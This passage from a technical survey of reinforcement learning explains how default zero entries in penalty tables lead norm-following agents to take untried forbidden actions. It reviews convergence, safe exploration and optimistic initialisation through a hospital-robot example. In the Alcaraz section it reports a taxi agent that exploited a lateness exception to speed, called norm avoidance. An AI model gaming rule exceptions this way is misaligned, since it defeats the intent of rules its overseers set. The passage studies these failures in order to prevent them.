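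Each additional label doubles the number of combinations the prover must check to build the set. With five actions, 10 labels require 5,120 runs of the prover and 20 labels require more than five million. Neufeld acknowledges that the set may become prohibitively large and suggests leaving out combinations that don't occur in any state.

A complete filter removes every default zero from the counts, so any zeros that remain are derived zeros. VC(J, through) becomes 3 before the robot has moved, and the reporting module would now write a report if the robot went through.

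The robot would still go through, because its choice starts with the penalty table, which the filter doesn't fill in. During training, the filter supplies the reward of −1 or 0 for each action the agent tries, but an action's penalty value doesn't change until the agent tries it. "Through" is untried, so it keeps its stored penalty value of 0, and the robot chooses it before looking at the counts.

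One response is to put the counts first. With correct counts, the robot at J would choose "left" and break one rule instead of three. It would still walk to J, because "stop" and "forward" both have a true count of 0 and a stored penalty value of 0, and "forward" has the higher task value. This order would also give up the foresight that led the merchant to accept one violation to avoid two.

The filter could also set the initial penalty values, with −1 for every pair that has a positive count. "Through" would start at −1, the value of "forward" would fall to −0.9 during training, and the robot would stop in the corridor. This works because "through" ends the episode. If an untried action broke no rule itself but led to a violation two steps later, the filter would give it a 0, and its long-run penalty value would still be too high.

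### Alcaraz's agent

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, uses a similar design. It builds on Neufeld's agent but replaces the theorem prover with a judge that weighs arguments from several stakeholders. In the main example, a self-driving taxi must follow traffic rules, and software models of the taxi company and the police generate arguments about exceptions. The taxi company's model might generate the argument that taxis may stop on the road to pick up customers, and the police model might generate the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby.

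The judge checks the state the agent has reached and returns −1 for each norm the agent has violated and 0 for each of the others. The agent adds these up and learns the totals in a violation table. It learns task rewards in a second table. An action that breaks three norms gets −3, so this design doesn't need a separate table of counts. The agent keeps the actions with the highest violation value and, from those, takes the one with the highest task value.

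Alcaraz states explicitly in a footnote that "the value 0 corresponds to no violation", and in a later one reads a value of −n as n violations. This is correct for the judge's signal as Alcaraz defines it, but not for a table entry that no signal has ever reached. If the table starts at zero, the entries at J are −1 for "left", −2 for "right" and 0 for the untried "through", so the agent chooses "through", whose true value is −3.

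Even when the agent has tried an action, a zero from the judge can reflect an unresolved dispute. If neither the stakeholders' arguments nor the order of priority among the stakeholders settles whether a norm applies, the judge treats the norm as not applying and returns 0.

A violation count of zero can also come from an exception that the agent has learned to exploit. In one version of the taxi world, the agent delayed picking up its passenger until evening, when an exception for lateness allowed it to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The fast driving broke no rule as written, but the exception wasn't meant to be used this way.

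Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 for the violation table when episodes have a definite end, so that distant violations count in full. This makes the agent more careful if the table is correct, but a default zero is also passed back to earlier steps without discounting. The true value of "forward" would be −1 instead of −0.9, but the learned value would still be 0.

#### A margin of tolerance

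Neufeld's and Alcaraz's agents both discard an action if its violation value is even slightly below the best. Alcaraz therefore offers a variant, δ-lexicographic selection, in which the agent keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the highest, then chooses among them by task value.

The margin has two purposes. The first is to let the agent accept a small risk of a violation in return for a larger reward. In Alcaraz's example, three actions have violation values of 0, −1 and −0.2 and task values of 10, 20 and 15. Strict selection takes the first action. With δ = 0.3, the agent also considers the third and takes it because its task value is higher. In one of the taxi experiments, an agent with a margin of 1 cut across the pavement and earned more reward, but committed one violation.

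The second purpose is to cope with values that haven't fully converged. Such values also cause problems for Neufeld's tie-break, which needs exact ties. With a learning rate of 0.1, 44 violations for "left" bring its penalty value to −0.990, and 22 violations for "right" bring its value to −0.902. Even without "through", the robot would turn right without using the counts, only because it had tried "right" less often. A margin of 0.1 would restore the tie.

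The margin isn't meant to deal with untried actions, and its effect on them is a matter of luck. At J, with the stored violation values of −1, −2 and 0, Alcaraz's agent would choose as follows:

| δ | Actions within the margin | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | through | through |
| 0.3 | through | through |
| 1 | left, through | left |
| 2 | left, right, through | right |

With δ = 1, the agent chooses correctly only because "left" earns a positive reward. If "left" and "right" had task values of −1 and −2, the agent would choose "through" at every value of δ, because the default zero for "through" would be the best entry in the task table too. Negative rewards are common. For example, Alcaraz's taxi loses a point on most steps to discourage delay.

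The published taxi experiments don't show whether this happens. The agent trained for two million steps and chose actions at random at least 10% of the time, so it probably tried every action in the states it visited often. In the basic version of the task, it learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. An agent trained on a fixed log couldn't try actions at random.

### Normative restraining bolts

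Another line of work by Neufeld and others has no count table. It uses a normative restraining bolt, which is a set of rules, each paired with a punishment. For each rule, a temporal logic formula describes the sequence of events that breaks it, and a small state machine tracks the agent's progress towards breaking it. When the agent breaks a rule, the program subtracts the punishment from the agent's ordinary reward. The agent therefore learns a single set of values that combines task rewards and punishments.

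A zero in such a table doesn't show compliance, because it might mean that nothing happened or that a reward of 5 and a punishment of 5 cancelled out. A default zero can still determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for each rule it breaks at J. The values are then 1 − 5 = −4 for "left", 2 − 10 = −8 for "right" and 0 − 15 = −15 for "through". If the table starts at zero and the agent has never tried "through", the entry for "through" is still 0, which is the highest of the three.

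Larger punishments don't help, because they lower the values of "left" and "right" but leave the value of the untried action, "through," at 0. With a punishment of only 0.5 per rule, the values of "left" and "right" would be 0.5 and 1, and the agent would turn right instead of going through, but only because the punishments were too weak to outweigh the rewards.

Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance makes this problem more likely. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the original restraining bolts gave a reward whenever a rule was satisfied, so an agent could try to prolong its run to collect more rewards for rules that weren't in force. The normative version introduced in 2024 uses punishments to prevent this. But punishments lower the values of tried actions, often below zero, and an untried action that starts at zero then has a higher value than all of them.

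A 2025 version by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculates how large the punishments must be to enforce a strict order of priority among the norms. They say it depends on modest state and action spaces, and programmers generally use tables for spaces of that size. If its table starts at zero, the example at J applies to it.

The state machines also increase the number of state-action pairs the agent has to try. The agent's state includes the state of each machine, so three machines with two states each can turn the robot's five pairs into as many as forty. A log may cover an action under one combination of machine states but not under the others.

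The 2026 version uses neural networks instead of a table, so it has no entries that default to zero. One variant estimates Q-values with a network, which extrapolates a value for an untried action. The other uses proximal policy optimization, which directly learns the probability of taking each action.

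## What exploration can settle, and at what cost

The simplest way to replace a default zero with a measured value is to try the action. One try of "through" would show the robot that the action breaks rules. Exploration means trying actions to learn about them, and the standard guarantee for Q-learning depends on it.

### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan prove that, under the conditions on rewards and learning rates given earlier, every entry of the Q-table converges to its true value with probability 1 if the agent tries every pair infinitely often. The condition on learning rates already requires this, because the rates for each pair must have an infinite sum, and each rate is below 1, so finitely many tries can only give a finite sum. Watkins and Dayan concede that infinitely many tries may look like a strong condition, but they say that no method could be guaranteed to find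 an optimal policy under a weaker one.

The theorem describes a limit, so it guarantees nothing about a particular entry after any finite number of steps. Suppose an agent doesn't try "through" in its first million steps, but tries it regularly from then on. The agent meets every condition of the theorem and its table converges, yet after a million steps the entry for "through" is still 0. The same would be true for any finite delay.

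Szepesvari's *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* gives a convergence rate for agents that draw their state-action pairs from a fixed probability distribution. Let R be the probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. If the discount factor γ is above 1/2 and R(1−γ) is below 1/2, the error after t steps is at most a constant times 1/t^(R(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and all state-action pairs equally likely, the exponent is 0.1, so halving this bound takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many steps. If the rarest pair comes up a tenth as often as the most common one, the exponent is 0.01 and halving the bound takes 2^100 times as many steps. If the agent never draws some pair, the exponent is 0 and the bound doesn't shrink at all. Learning may be faster than the bound implies.

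### How long random exploration takes

An ε-greedy agent gives every action some probability. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that such an agent visits every state in the limit if the world is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. But this can take a very long time.

Suppose an agent has four actions in each state and ε is 0.1. A particular action that isn't the greedy one then has a probability of 0.1/4, or 1 in 40. If an untried pair lies off the greedy path, so that the agent must make three particular exploratory moves in a row to try it, the probability is 1/40³. With one opportunity per episode, that is once in 64,000 episodes on average:

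| Exploratory moves in a row | Average episodes, ε = 0.1 | Average episodes, all actions random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 64 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 256 |

These figures assume that the initial values don't make the agent more likely to try the pair. After 64,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never tried the three-move pair. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 192,000 episodes.

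Programmers often lower ε as training goes on, so that the agent makes more use of what it has learned. This can break the theorem's main condition. If ε is 1/k in the k-th episode, the probability of the three moves in that episode is 1/(4k)³. These probabilities sum to less than 0.02 over infinitely many episodes, so the agent has a more than 98% chance of never trying the pair, however long it trains.

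### Cover time and reward-free exploration

The cover time is the expected number of steps until the agent has tried every pair at least once. For the robot, episodes are easier to count than steps. If the robot starts each episode in K and picks all its actions at random, it takes about 11 episodes to try all five pairs.

In other worlds the cover time grows exponentially. One example is a row of rooms with two actions in each, one leading to the next room and the other back to the first. An agent that acts at random needs 2,046 moves on average to get through ten rooms, and about 2.1 million to get through twenty.

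An agent that plans can do much better. In reward-free exploration, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, the agent first explores without any task reward, aiming directly for coverage. The data it collects must then be good enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function the programmer supplies.

One way to do this is to reward the agent for visiting places it knows little about. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) describes a method in which the agent counts its visits to each state-action pair, n(s,a), and gets an artificial reward proportional to 1/n(s,a). The agent also estimates where each action leads and uses these estimates to plan routes to pairs with low counts. In the row of rooms, an agent that has found the first nine correct actions can repeat them on purpose and then experiment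 in the tenth room.

According to Huang and colleagues, the best methods of this kind need on the order of HS²A/η² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and η the permitted error, with rewards scaled so that the total for an episode is at most 1. For 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 40 million episodes. That is a lot for a small world, but the number grows only polynomially, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by four.

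The guarantee covers the value of a policy, not every entry in the table. If no policy reaches a state-action pair in more than one episode in a thousand, ignoring that pair changes the value of any policy by at most 0.001. The agent can therefore achieve an error of 0.1 without ever trying the pair, and a safety check that looked it up would still find the default value.

Some pairs stay untried under every exploration method because the agent can't reach them. Suppose the building has a second junction behind a door that is locked during training. However long the robot explores, its visit counts for that junction will stay at 0. If someone unlocks the door after training, the robot may go in and choose among actions it has never tried there.

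### Learning that an action breaks a rule by breaking it

Trying "through" even once would break three rules. An agent that learns only by trial must take every forbidden action at least once to identify them all. Huang and colleagues say that a learner with no other information will inevitably violate its constraints.

This may not matter in a simulation, where Neufeld's merchant can fight bandits any number of times without hurting anyone. But a simulation only reveals the violations that its programmers modelled, and a robot in a real hospital can't be allowed to enter every ward to learn which ones are private.

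A limit on harm can also restrict the data that the agent needs most. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) studies how to collect data for estimating the value of a policy while keeping an average safety score close to that of a known baseline. In a constructed problem with three actions, the baseline action has a safety score of 0.5, the second scores slightly higher and the third scores 0. The third action's rewards vary far more than those of the other two, with a variance of 0.25 against 0.001, so an accurate estimate requires trying it many times.

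If the policy being evaluated uses the three actions equally often, Mukherjee and colleagues' formula for the ideal data gives the third action about 89% of the tries. Now suppose the total safety score must stay above 90% of the baseline's, in which case the second action scores 0.6. The third action can then have at most 25% of the tries, even if the agent spends all the others on the second. They prove that in this problem no algorithm, even one that knows the variances in advance, can satisfy the constraint and still gather data efficiently enough to reach their target error rate.

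### Moves that cannot be undone

Some actions also prevent any further exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most exploration algorithms assume an ergodic world, in which an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Most physical systems aren't ergodic. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't try something else.

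Suppose that "left" and "through" each led to a staircase that the robot could go down but not up. In a single run it could try only one of them, and the other would stay untried. The convergence theorem would be no use, because the robot couldn't try either action more than once. Training in episodes hides this problem, because it requires something to put the robot back in K at the end of each episode. In practice this may be a person carrying it upstairs. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* makes this explicit by giving the agent an action for requesting human help when it gets into a state it can't leave.

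Moldovan and Abbeel instead require the agent to remain able to return to its starting state. A policy is safe at level 0.8, for example, if an agent recalled at a random moment could return with a probability of at least 0.8, given its current beliefs about the world. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the agent chooses the one that explores best.

To visit a state safely, the agent needs a return plan that works with the information it has. In one of the paper's examples, the agent knows that one of two routes leads back from a certain state, but each is equally likely to be the right one. Going there is unsafe even though a way back exists, because the agent doesn't know which route to take.

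This kind of safety also can't always be assigned to individual state-action pairs. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterwards and how often. Repeated risks cause the same problem. If an action has a 1% chance of leaving the robot stuck each time, the probability that the robot is still free is 0.802 after 22 tries and 0.794 after 23. At a safety level of 0.8, the first 22 tries are acceptable but the 23rd isn't, and a check that approves or rejects a pair once and for all can't express that limit.

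Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always gives the answer. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a program can check efficiently. Any policy that passes is safe, but the condition may also rule out some safe policies.

In a workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel test the idea on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can always go down but can't climb more than one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares only when it enters a new one. R-max, an ordinary explorer that gets a bonus for uncovering unknown squares, went down cliffs and got trapped. The safe explorer first made sure it could get back, and mapped the whole region it could explore reversibly.

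But a robot that enters a private ward it isn't allowed in has broken a rule, even if it can come out again. Requiring that the agent be able to return protects its ability to continue learning, so the programmer has to add any other limits on harm separately.

### Learning from a damage signal

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that the agent will do some damage in training and try to limit it. After each action the agent receives a damage signal d, which is 1 for an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. It keeps a barrier table, B, whose entries are 0 (presumed safe) or −∞ (unsafe).

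Every entry starts at 0, so the learner begins with the same default as the faulty check at J. It uses that default differently, however. It keeps drawing pairs at random from all those still marked 0, so it goes on testing the presumption of safety. After each draw it applies this update:

B(s,a) ← B(s,a) + log(1−d) + max B(s′,a′)

If there was no damage, log(1−d) is 0. If there was damage, it is log 0, which the method treats as −∞. The maximum is over the actions in the next state, so it is −∞ only if all of them are already marked unsafe. There is no learning rate, and an entry that reaches −∞ stays there.

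If any broken rule counts as damage, the learner might draw the robot's pairs in this order:

| Draw | Pair | Damage signal | Best entry in the next state | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K, forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | J, left | 1 | episode ends | −∞ |
| 3 | J, right | 1 | episode ends | −∞ |
| 4 | K, forward | 0 | 0, from "through" | 0 |
| 5 | J, through | 1 | episode ends | −∞ |
| 6 | K, forward | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

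The sixth draw correctly marks "forward" as unsafe, although that step itself does no damage. The learner gets this right because it can try the missing action. If it learned from the robot's training log instead, the fifth draw would never happen, and it would fail just as the penalty table did.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of draws until the learner has identified every unsafe pair is at most

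(L+1) × |S||A|/ρ × log(|S||A|+1)

Here |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can happen. L is the lag, the longest possible delay between an unsafe choice and the damage it leads to. The robot has five pairs, ρ is 1 because nothing is random, and L is 1, so the bound is 2 × 5 × log 6, or about 18 draws. The exact average in this world is about 8.7 draws.

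An unsafe pair that the learner hasn't yet identified has the same 0 in the barrier table as a safe one, so the learner can't detect when it has found every unsafe pair. If the programmer knows L and ρ, a second formula from the paper gives a number of draws that is enough to find them all with any chosen probability. For the robot, about 100 draws give 99% confidence. Without L and ρ, a pair with a 0 is only presumed safe.

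The learner discards a pair the first time it causes damage, so each pair can cause damage at most once. The robot would therefore have three damaging episodes, one for each action at J, and would break six rules. The paper also counts exposure, meaning every use of an unsafe pair whether or not damage follows, and shows that its expected total is finite too. An action that causes damage one time in a thousand takes 1,000 tries on average to cause any, and every try before that looks safe.

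Discarding an action after one damaging event makes sense only if the designer tolerates no risk. With a tolerance of 10%, an action might be acceptable despite a few unlucky results, so Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that requires more evidence. Suppose the test should detect actions that cause damage more than 10% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly discarding an action that causes damage 5% of the time. Their upper bound on the average number of tries is then about 146 for each unsafe action, which means roughly 15 or more damaging events if the agent uses them all.

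The theorem for state-action pairs assumes that the learner can sample any pair at will, as though someone could place the robot at J and tell it to go through. In an experiment, a simulated robot instead moved around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. It learned its barrier table over two million episodes, each of which began in a random position and ended after 100 steps or a collision.

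The researchers then trained an agent to reach a goal using this table and compared it with an ordinary Q-learning agent. The agent with the table reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while the ordinary agent reached it in about half, whether it had trained for 20,000 or 50,000 episodes. This suggests that knowing which actions are unsafe makes the task easier to learn, but the comparison doesn't count the two million episodes it took to build the table.

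Like the penalty table, the barrier table can't replace violation counts. All three actions at J end up at −∞, so a robot already there can't use the table to choose the least bad one.

### Exploring under a safety constraint

Tabular-SWEET, the method that Huang and colleagues developed for small worlds, limits harm from the first episode, but it requires much more information at the start than the damage-signal learner does. The agent doesn't know where its actions lead, but it knows the cost of every action in every state and has a baseline policy already shown to be safe. It also knows a lower bound, κ, on how far the baseline's expected cost lies below the permitted limit, τ.

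The agent begins with the baseline policy and updates its visit counts and estimated transition probabilities after each episode. It can then estimate any policy's cost and add a margin for uncertainty, which is larger if the policy often uses state-action pairs with low visit counts. A policy is eligible only if the sum is at most τ. If the estimates aren't yet accurate enough even for the baseline, the agent keeps using the baseline. Otherwise it picks the eligible policy with the most uncertainty, because it will learn the most from that policy.

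Where the program has little data, it assumes by default that every next state is equally likely. But the low visit count adds a large margin to the cost of any policy that relies on this assumption, so the default can't be mistaken for evidence.

Huang and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the policy in every exploration episode has an expected cost of at most τ. They call this zero constraint violation, but the agent may still take forbidden actions. If the costs at J are 1/3 for "left", 2/3 for "right" and 1 for "through", and τ is 0.05, the robot may go through in one episode in twenty, or 50,000 times in a million episodes.

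These rare trips let the method learn about policies that would exceed the limit if it followed them all the time. The proof uses a mixture that follows a risky policy in a small share of episodes and the baseline in the rest. This mixture stays within the limit, and reducing uncertainty about it also reduces uncertainty about the risky policy.

If the constraint applies only during exploration, the method needs on the order of

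(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/η² + 1/κ²)

episodes, where Δ is the gap between τ and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Without a constraint, the figure is HS²A/η². The paper's claim that safety costs almost nothing extra therefore treats Δ and κ as constants. In the earlier example with 100 states, the unconstrained formula gave 40 million episodes. With Δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the new one gives 2 billion, or fifty times as many. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

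As τ approaches 0, Δ and κ must also approach 0 and the number of episodes grows without limit, so the method can't handle a rule that the agent must never break. It also can't discover which actions are forbidden, because it takes the costs as given. A robot given those costs would already have "through" marked as breaking three rules, and exploration would add that "forward" leads to J.

### Which untried pairs exploration can remove

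Exploration can settle a state-action pair if the agent can reach it, can keep learning afterwards and does no unacceptable harm by trying it. Many pairs in games and simulations meet these conditions, and it makes sense to send the agent to those with low visit counts instead of waiting for random moves to reach them. In a deterministic world, one try shows the immediate result. If the result is random, the number of tries needed depends on how rare a violation the designer needs to detect.

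The robot can learn about "through" by trying it if the designer will accept one episode that breaks three rules. If "through" leads into an operating theatre, even one such episode is unacceptable, so the robot has to judge the action without trying it. The same applies to an action that would disable the robot, to everything behind the locked door, and to any state-action pair missing from a log if the agent can't act before it is deployed.

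Information about these pairs must come from somewhere other than a trial. The rules may be written in a form that a theorem prover can apply, or a person may supply the costs. Tried pairs may also provide evidence about similar ones. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), for example, describes a method that starts from pairs known to be safe and estimates whether nearby states are safe before the agent visits them. Without any such information, the entry keeps the initial value the programmer gave it.

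## Optimistic initial values for rewards and for penalties

A programmer can choose the initial values so that even a greedy agent explores. An optimistic initial value is at or above the highest total the state-action pair could have. The agent takes the action with the highest entry, earns less than that entry and lowers the entry. Once another action has the highest entry, the agent tries that one.

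Suppose a greedy robot learns with α = 0.5 and starts every episode at J, where the task rewards are 1 for "left", 2 for "right" and 0 for "through". If every entry starts at 0 and the robot tries "left" before "right", the entry for "left" rises to 0.5 while the others stay at 0, so the robot turns left forever. This happens in half of all runs.

If every entry starts at 10 instead, the first left turn lowers the entry for "left" to 5.5, and the robot next tries the actions still at 10. In total, it goes left four times and through three times. After that it always turns right, and the entry for "right" approaches 2 from above.

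The programmer rarely knows the true values in advance but often knows R_max, the largest reward possible on one step. An agent that received R_max on every step forever would collect R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max/(1−γ), so no true Q-value can be higher. For the robot, this limit is 2/0.1 = 20. But starting too high slows learning. With α = 0.1, the entry for "left" takes 28 tries to fall below 2 if it starts at 20, but only 7 if it starts at 3.

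Because Q-learning bootstraps, the entry for "forward" in the corridor stays high while J has an untried action with a high entry, so the robot keeps returning to J until it has tried every action there.

### Algorithms with proofs

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) formally justified the idea in *R-max*. They note that a well-known textbook had previously called the idea a simple trick and a survey had listed it among ad hoc techniques.

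In R-max, the agent estimates where each action leads and what reward it gives, and plans with these estimates. Every state-action pair starts as "unknown". The agent assumes that an unknown pair gives a reward of R_max and leads to a fictitious state where every action gives R_max. It records the true reward on the first try. After a set number of tries, it marks the pair "known" and replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies.

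In R-max, as in the altered process that Fujimoto and colleagues derived for batch learning, an untried action leads to an invented state. But an R-max agent acts in the world, so the invented state draws it to try the action, and its observations then replace the invented outcome.

Brafman and Tennenholtz show that the agent's plan either earns a near-optimal reward in the real world or has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair. Each pair stays unknown for only a limited number of tries, so exploration has to end. They prove that, with high probability, the agent's average reward comes close to the best achievable, and that the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the world. Even with two states, a planning horizon of two steps, a top reward of 2 and an error setting of 0.1, their formula requires about 33 million tries before a pair counts as known.

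Delayed Q-learning has a similar guarantee without a model of the world. Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, assume rewards between 0 and 1, so every entry starts at 1/(1−γ). The agent always acts greedily. It collects m targets for a pair before considering a change to its entry, then replaces the entry with their average plus a small bonus, but only if this lowers the entry by at least a set amount. Each entry can therefore only decrease, and only a limited number of times.

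With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but about SA/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For five state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to five trillion steps. The bound covers even the hardest possible environment of that size, and the robot's building is much easier.

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, stay closer to ordinary Q-learning. Their episodes last H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so every entry starts at H, the largest possible return. The learning rate on the t-th try of a state-action pair is (H+1)/(H+t), which equals 1 on the first try, so the first update erases the initial value. To keep the entry optimistic afterwards, the agent adds a confidence bonus to each target, proportional to √(H³/t) up to a logarithmic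 factor. The bonus shrinks as the agent gathers evidence, reaching a tenth of its first size by the 100th try.

Jin and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. After T steps the regret is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAT), so four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average loss per episode. A more careful bonus improves the regret bound to √(H³SAT) for large T, and no algorithm can do better than √(H²SAT) in general. In their comparison, ε-greedy Q-learning that starts from zero can take a number of episodes exponential in H, because its regret can grow in proportion to T until it reaches the order of A^(H/2), which is about a million for 4 actions and 20 steps.

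According to *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025), Yang and others showed in 2021 that the regret of Jin and colleagues' algorithm grows only logarithmically if the best action is always better than the others by a positive gap. Another algorithm, RandQL, explores by randomizing its learning rates.

### Restoring optimism with a visit count

In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) observe that a neural network's initial outputs are usually close to zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so the network's initial values are pessimistic. Raising them before training doesn't help for long, because updates for tried actions also change the values of untried ones.

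They therefore leave the learned value alone and add a bonus that depends on the visit count:

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C/(n(s,a)+1)^M

C sets the size of the bonus and M how quickly it shrinks. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute the maximum in the update rule. For the robot, with C = 20, M = 2 and every Q-value starting at 0, the values of Q⁺ at J are as follows, if the first try sets each Q-value to the measured reward:

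| Tries of the action | left | right | through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 4.22 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 0.80 |

The value for "right" never falls below 2, so the robot stops going left after four tries and stops going through after three. It explores as thoroughly as it did with initial values of 10, although its stored values started at zero.

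Rashid and colleagues prove a regret bound for the tabular case when M is at least 1. It has the same order as Jin and colleagues' first bound, up to logarithmic factors. Their tabular version also keeps the confidence bonus on each target. They show that without this bonus, an agent can give up on an action that gives a high reward only some of the time, because the count bonus may shrink to almost nothing during a series of unlucky tries.

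A novelty reward on its own isn't enough either. In one of the paper's examples, the only state has two actions, which give rewards of 0.1 and 1. A greedy agent whose value estimates start at zero has a 50% chance of trying the worse action first, in which case it never tries the other. A novelty reward doesn't change this, because the agent gets it only for the action it has taken.

### Zero is already optimistic in a penalty table

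The best possible reward in a penalty table is 0, so R_max/(1−γ) is also 0. A programmer who fills both tables with zeros therefore starts the robot's task table at its lowest possible value and its penalty table at its highest.

This can help a greedy agent that is still learning. Suppose the robot has learned from its log, with penalties of −1 for "left" and "right", and then continues to learn in the building. It uses Neufeld's selection rule, with penalties first, then violation counts, then task values, and a learning rate of 1/n(s,a). Its first three episodes from the corridor are:

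| Episode | The robot's actions | Rules broken | Change in the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward, through | 3 | "through" gets a penalty value of −1 and a count of 3 |
| 2 | forward, left | 1 | the penalty value of "forward" falls below 0 |
| 3 | stop | 0 | none |

The robot chose "through" because its value was still the default zero, and trying it once corrected that value. In the second episode, the three penalty values at J tied, so the robot chose "left" by its count, and the update for "forward" used the corrected values at J. From the third episode on, "stop" had the highest penalty value in the corridor, and the robot broke no more rules.

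A constant learning rate slows the correction. With α = 0.1 and the unconverged penalty values from earlier, −0.990 for "left" and −0.902 for "right", trying "through" once sets its count to 3 but lowers its penalty value only to −0.1, which is still the highest at J. If the robot keeps returning to J, it goes through 22 times in a row and breaks 66 rules before the penalty value for "through" falls as low as the one for "right".

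If the robot stops learning before the first of these episodes, the entry stays at zero, and a safety check approves "through" every time. Optimistic initial values work by leading the robot to try actions, and they don't make the entry for an untried action accurate.

The proofs do not help a safety check either. Strehl and Li show that, with high probability, every entry in delayed Q-learning stays at or above its true value. An entry in a penalty table can therefore make an action look better than it is, which a safety check must rule out. Strehl and Li describe optimism as useful for safe exploration, but their theorem only limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is far from optimal. It allows the agent to take a forbidden action as often as it needs to learn its value.

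### How a known action can hide an untried one

An optimistic penalty table doesn't always lead the agent to try an untried action, even during learning. As with "wait" at J, it only ties with a known compliant action, and the agent chooses between them by their task values.

Suppose the building has a pharmacy where the robot can "deliver" medicine or "unlock" a cupboard that it is forbidden to open. Each action ends the episode. The robot has often delivered medicine and has never unlocked the cupboard:

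| Action | Stored penalty | Stored count | Stored task value | True penalty | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliver | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| unlock | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The actions tie on penalty value and count, and the robot delivers because 5 is more than 0. It will do the same on every later visit, so "unlock" stays untried and a safety check keeps approving it. The theorem that Q-learning converges doesn't apply, because it requires the agent to keep trying every state-action pair.

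The robot's behaviour does not reveal the problem. If it had started in the pharmacy with both tables at zero, it would have picked its first action at random. In half of all runs it would have unlocked the cupboard first, recorded a violation and delivered medicine from then on, and in the other half it would have delivered medicine from the start. After the first action, the robot would behave identically in all runs, but its penalty table would be correct only in those where it had unlocked the cupboard.

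The wrong entry starts to matter when the task changes. If the hospital no longer needs deliveries and each one now earns −1, the task value of "deliver" falls from 5 towards −1. With α = 0.1, the value drops below 0 after 18 more deliveries, and the robot unlocks the cupboard on its next visit. If the robot is still learning, it then records the violation.

Suppose an engineer copies the penalty table and violation counts into a safety check for a second robot, which earns a reward of 3 for unlocking cupboards. The check approves "unlock" because the first robot has a long record with no violations, even though that robot never tried the action. If the check only reads the copied values, they will stay wrong no matter how many times the second robot unlocks the cupboard.

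#### Starting the task table high

An optimistic task table makes the first robot try both actions. With a top reward of 5 and γ = 0.9, the programmer would start every task value at 50. If α is 0.1, the first delivery lowers the value of "deliver" to 45.5. The two actions still tie on penalty value and count, so on its second visit the robot unlocks the cupboard and records a violation.

Even at this slow learning rate, the robot never chooses "unlock" again after one violation here, because the action's penalty value falls to −0.1, below the 0 for "deliver". At J, by contrast, no compliant action was available and the robot had to repeat its mistake.

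The drawback of an optimistic task table is that the robot tries every forbidden action in each state it keeps visiting. Suppose a room has one compliant action with a positive reward and forty forbidden ones, all of which end the episode, and the robot starts without a log. With an optimistic task table, the robot breaks the rules forty times, after which the penalty table has no default zeros for that room. With a task table that starts at 0, it breaks the rules twenty times on average before it finds the compliant action and settles on it. The other twenty forbidden actions still have default zeros, so a safety check would approve them.

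The count bonus of Rashid and colleagues could serve the same purpose inside the penalty table. With a bonus of C for an untried pair and less for a tried one, "unlock" would have a higher total than "deliver" whatever the task rewards were. The programmer would have to keep the bonus out of the values that the safety check uses, because the bonus is meant to make the agent try actions whose consequences it doesn't know.

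### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

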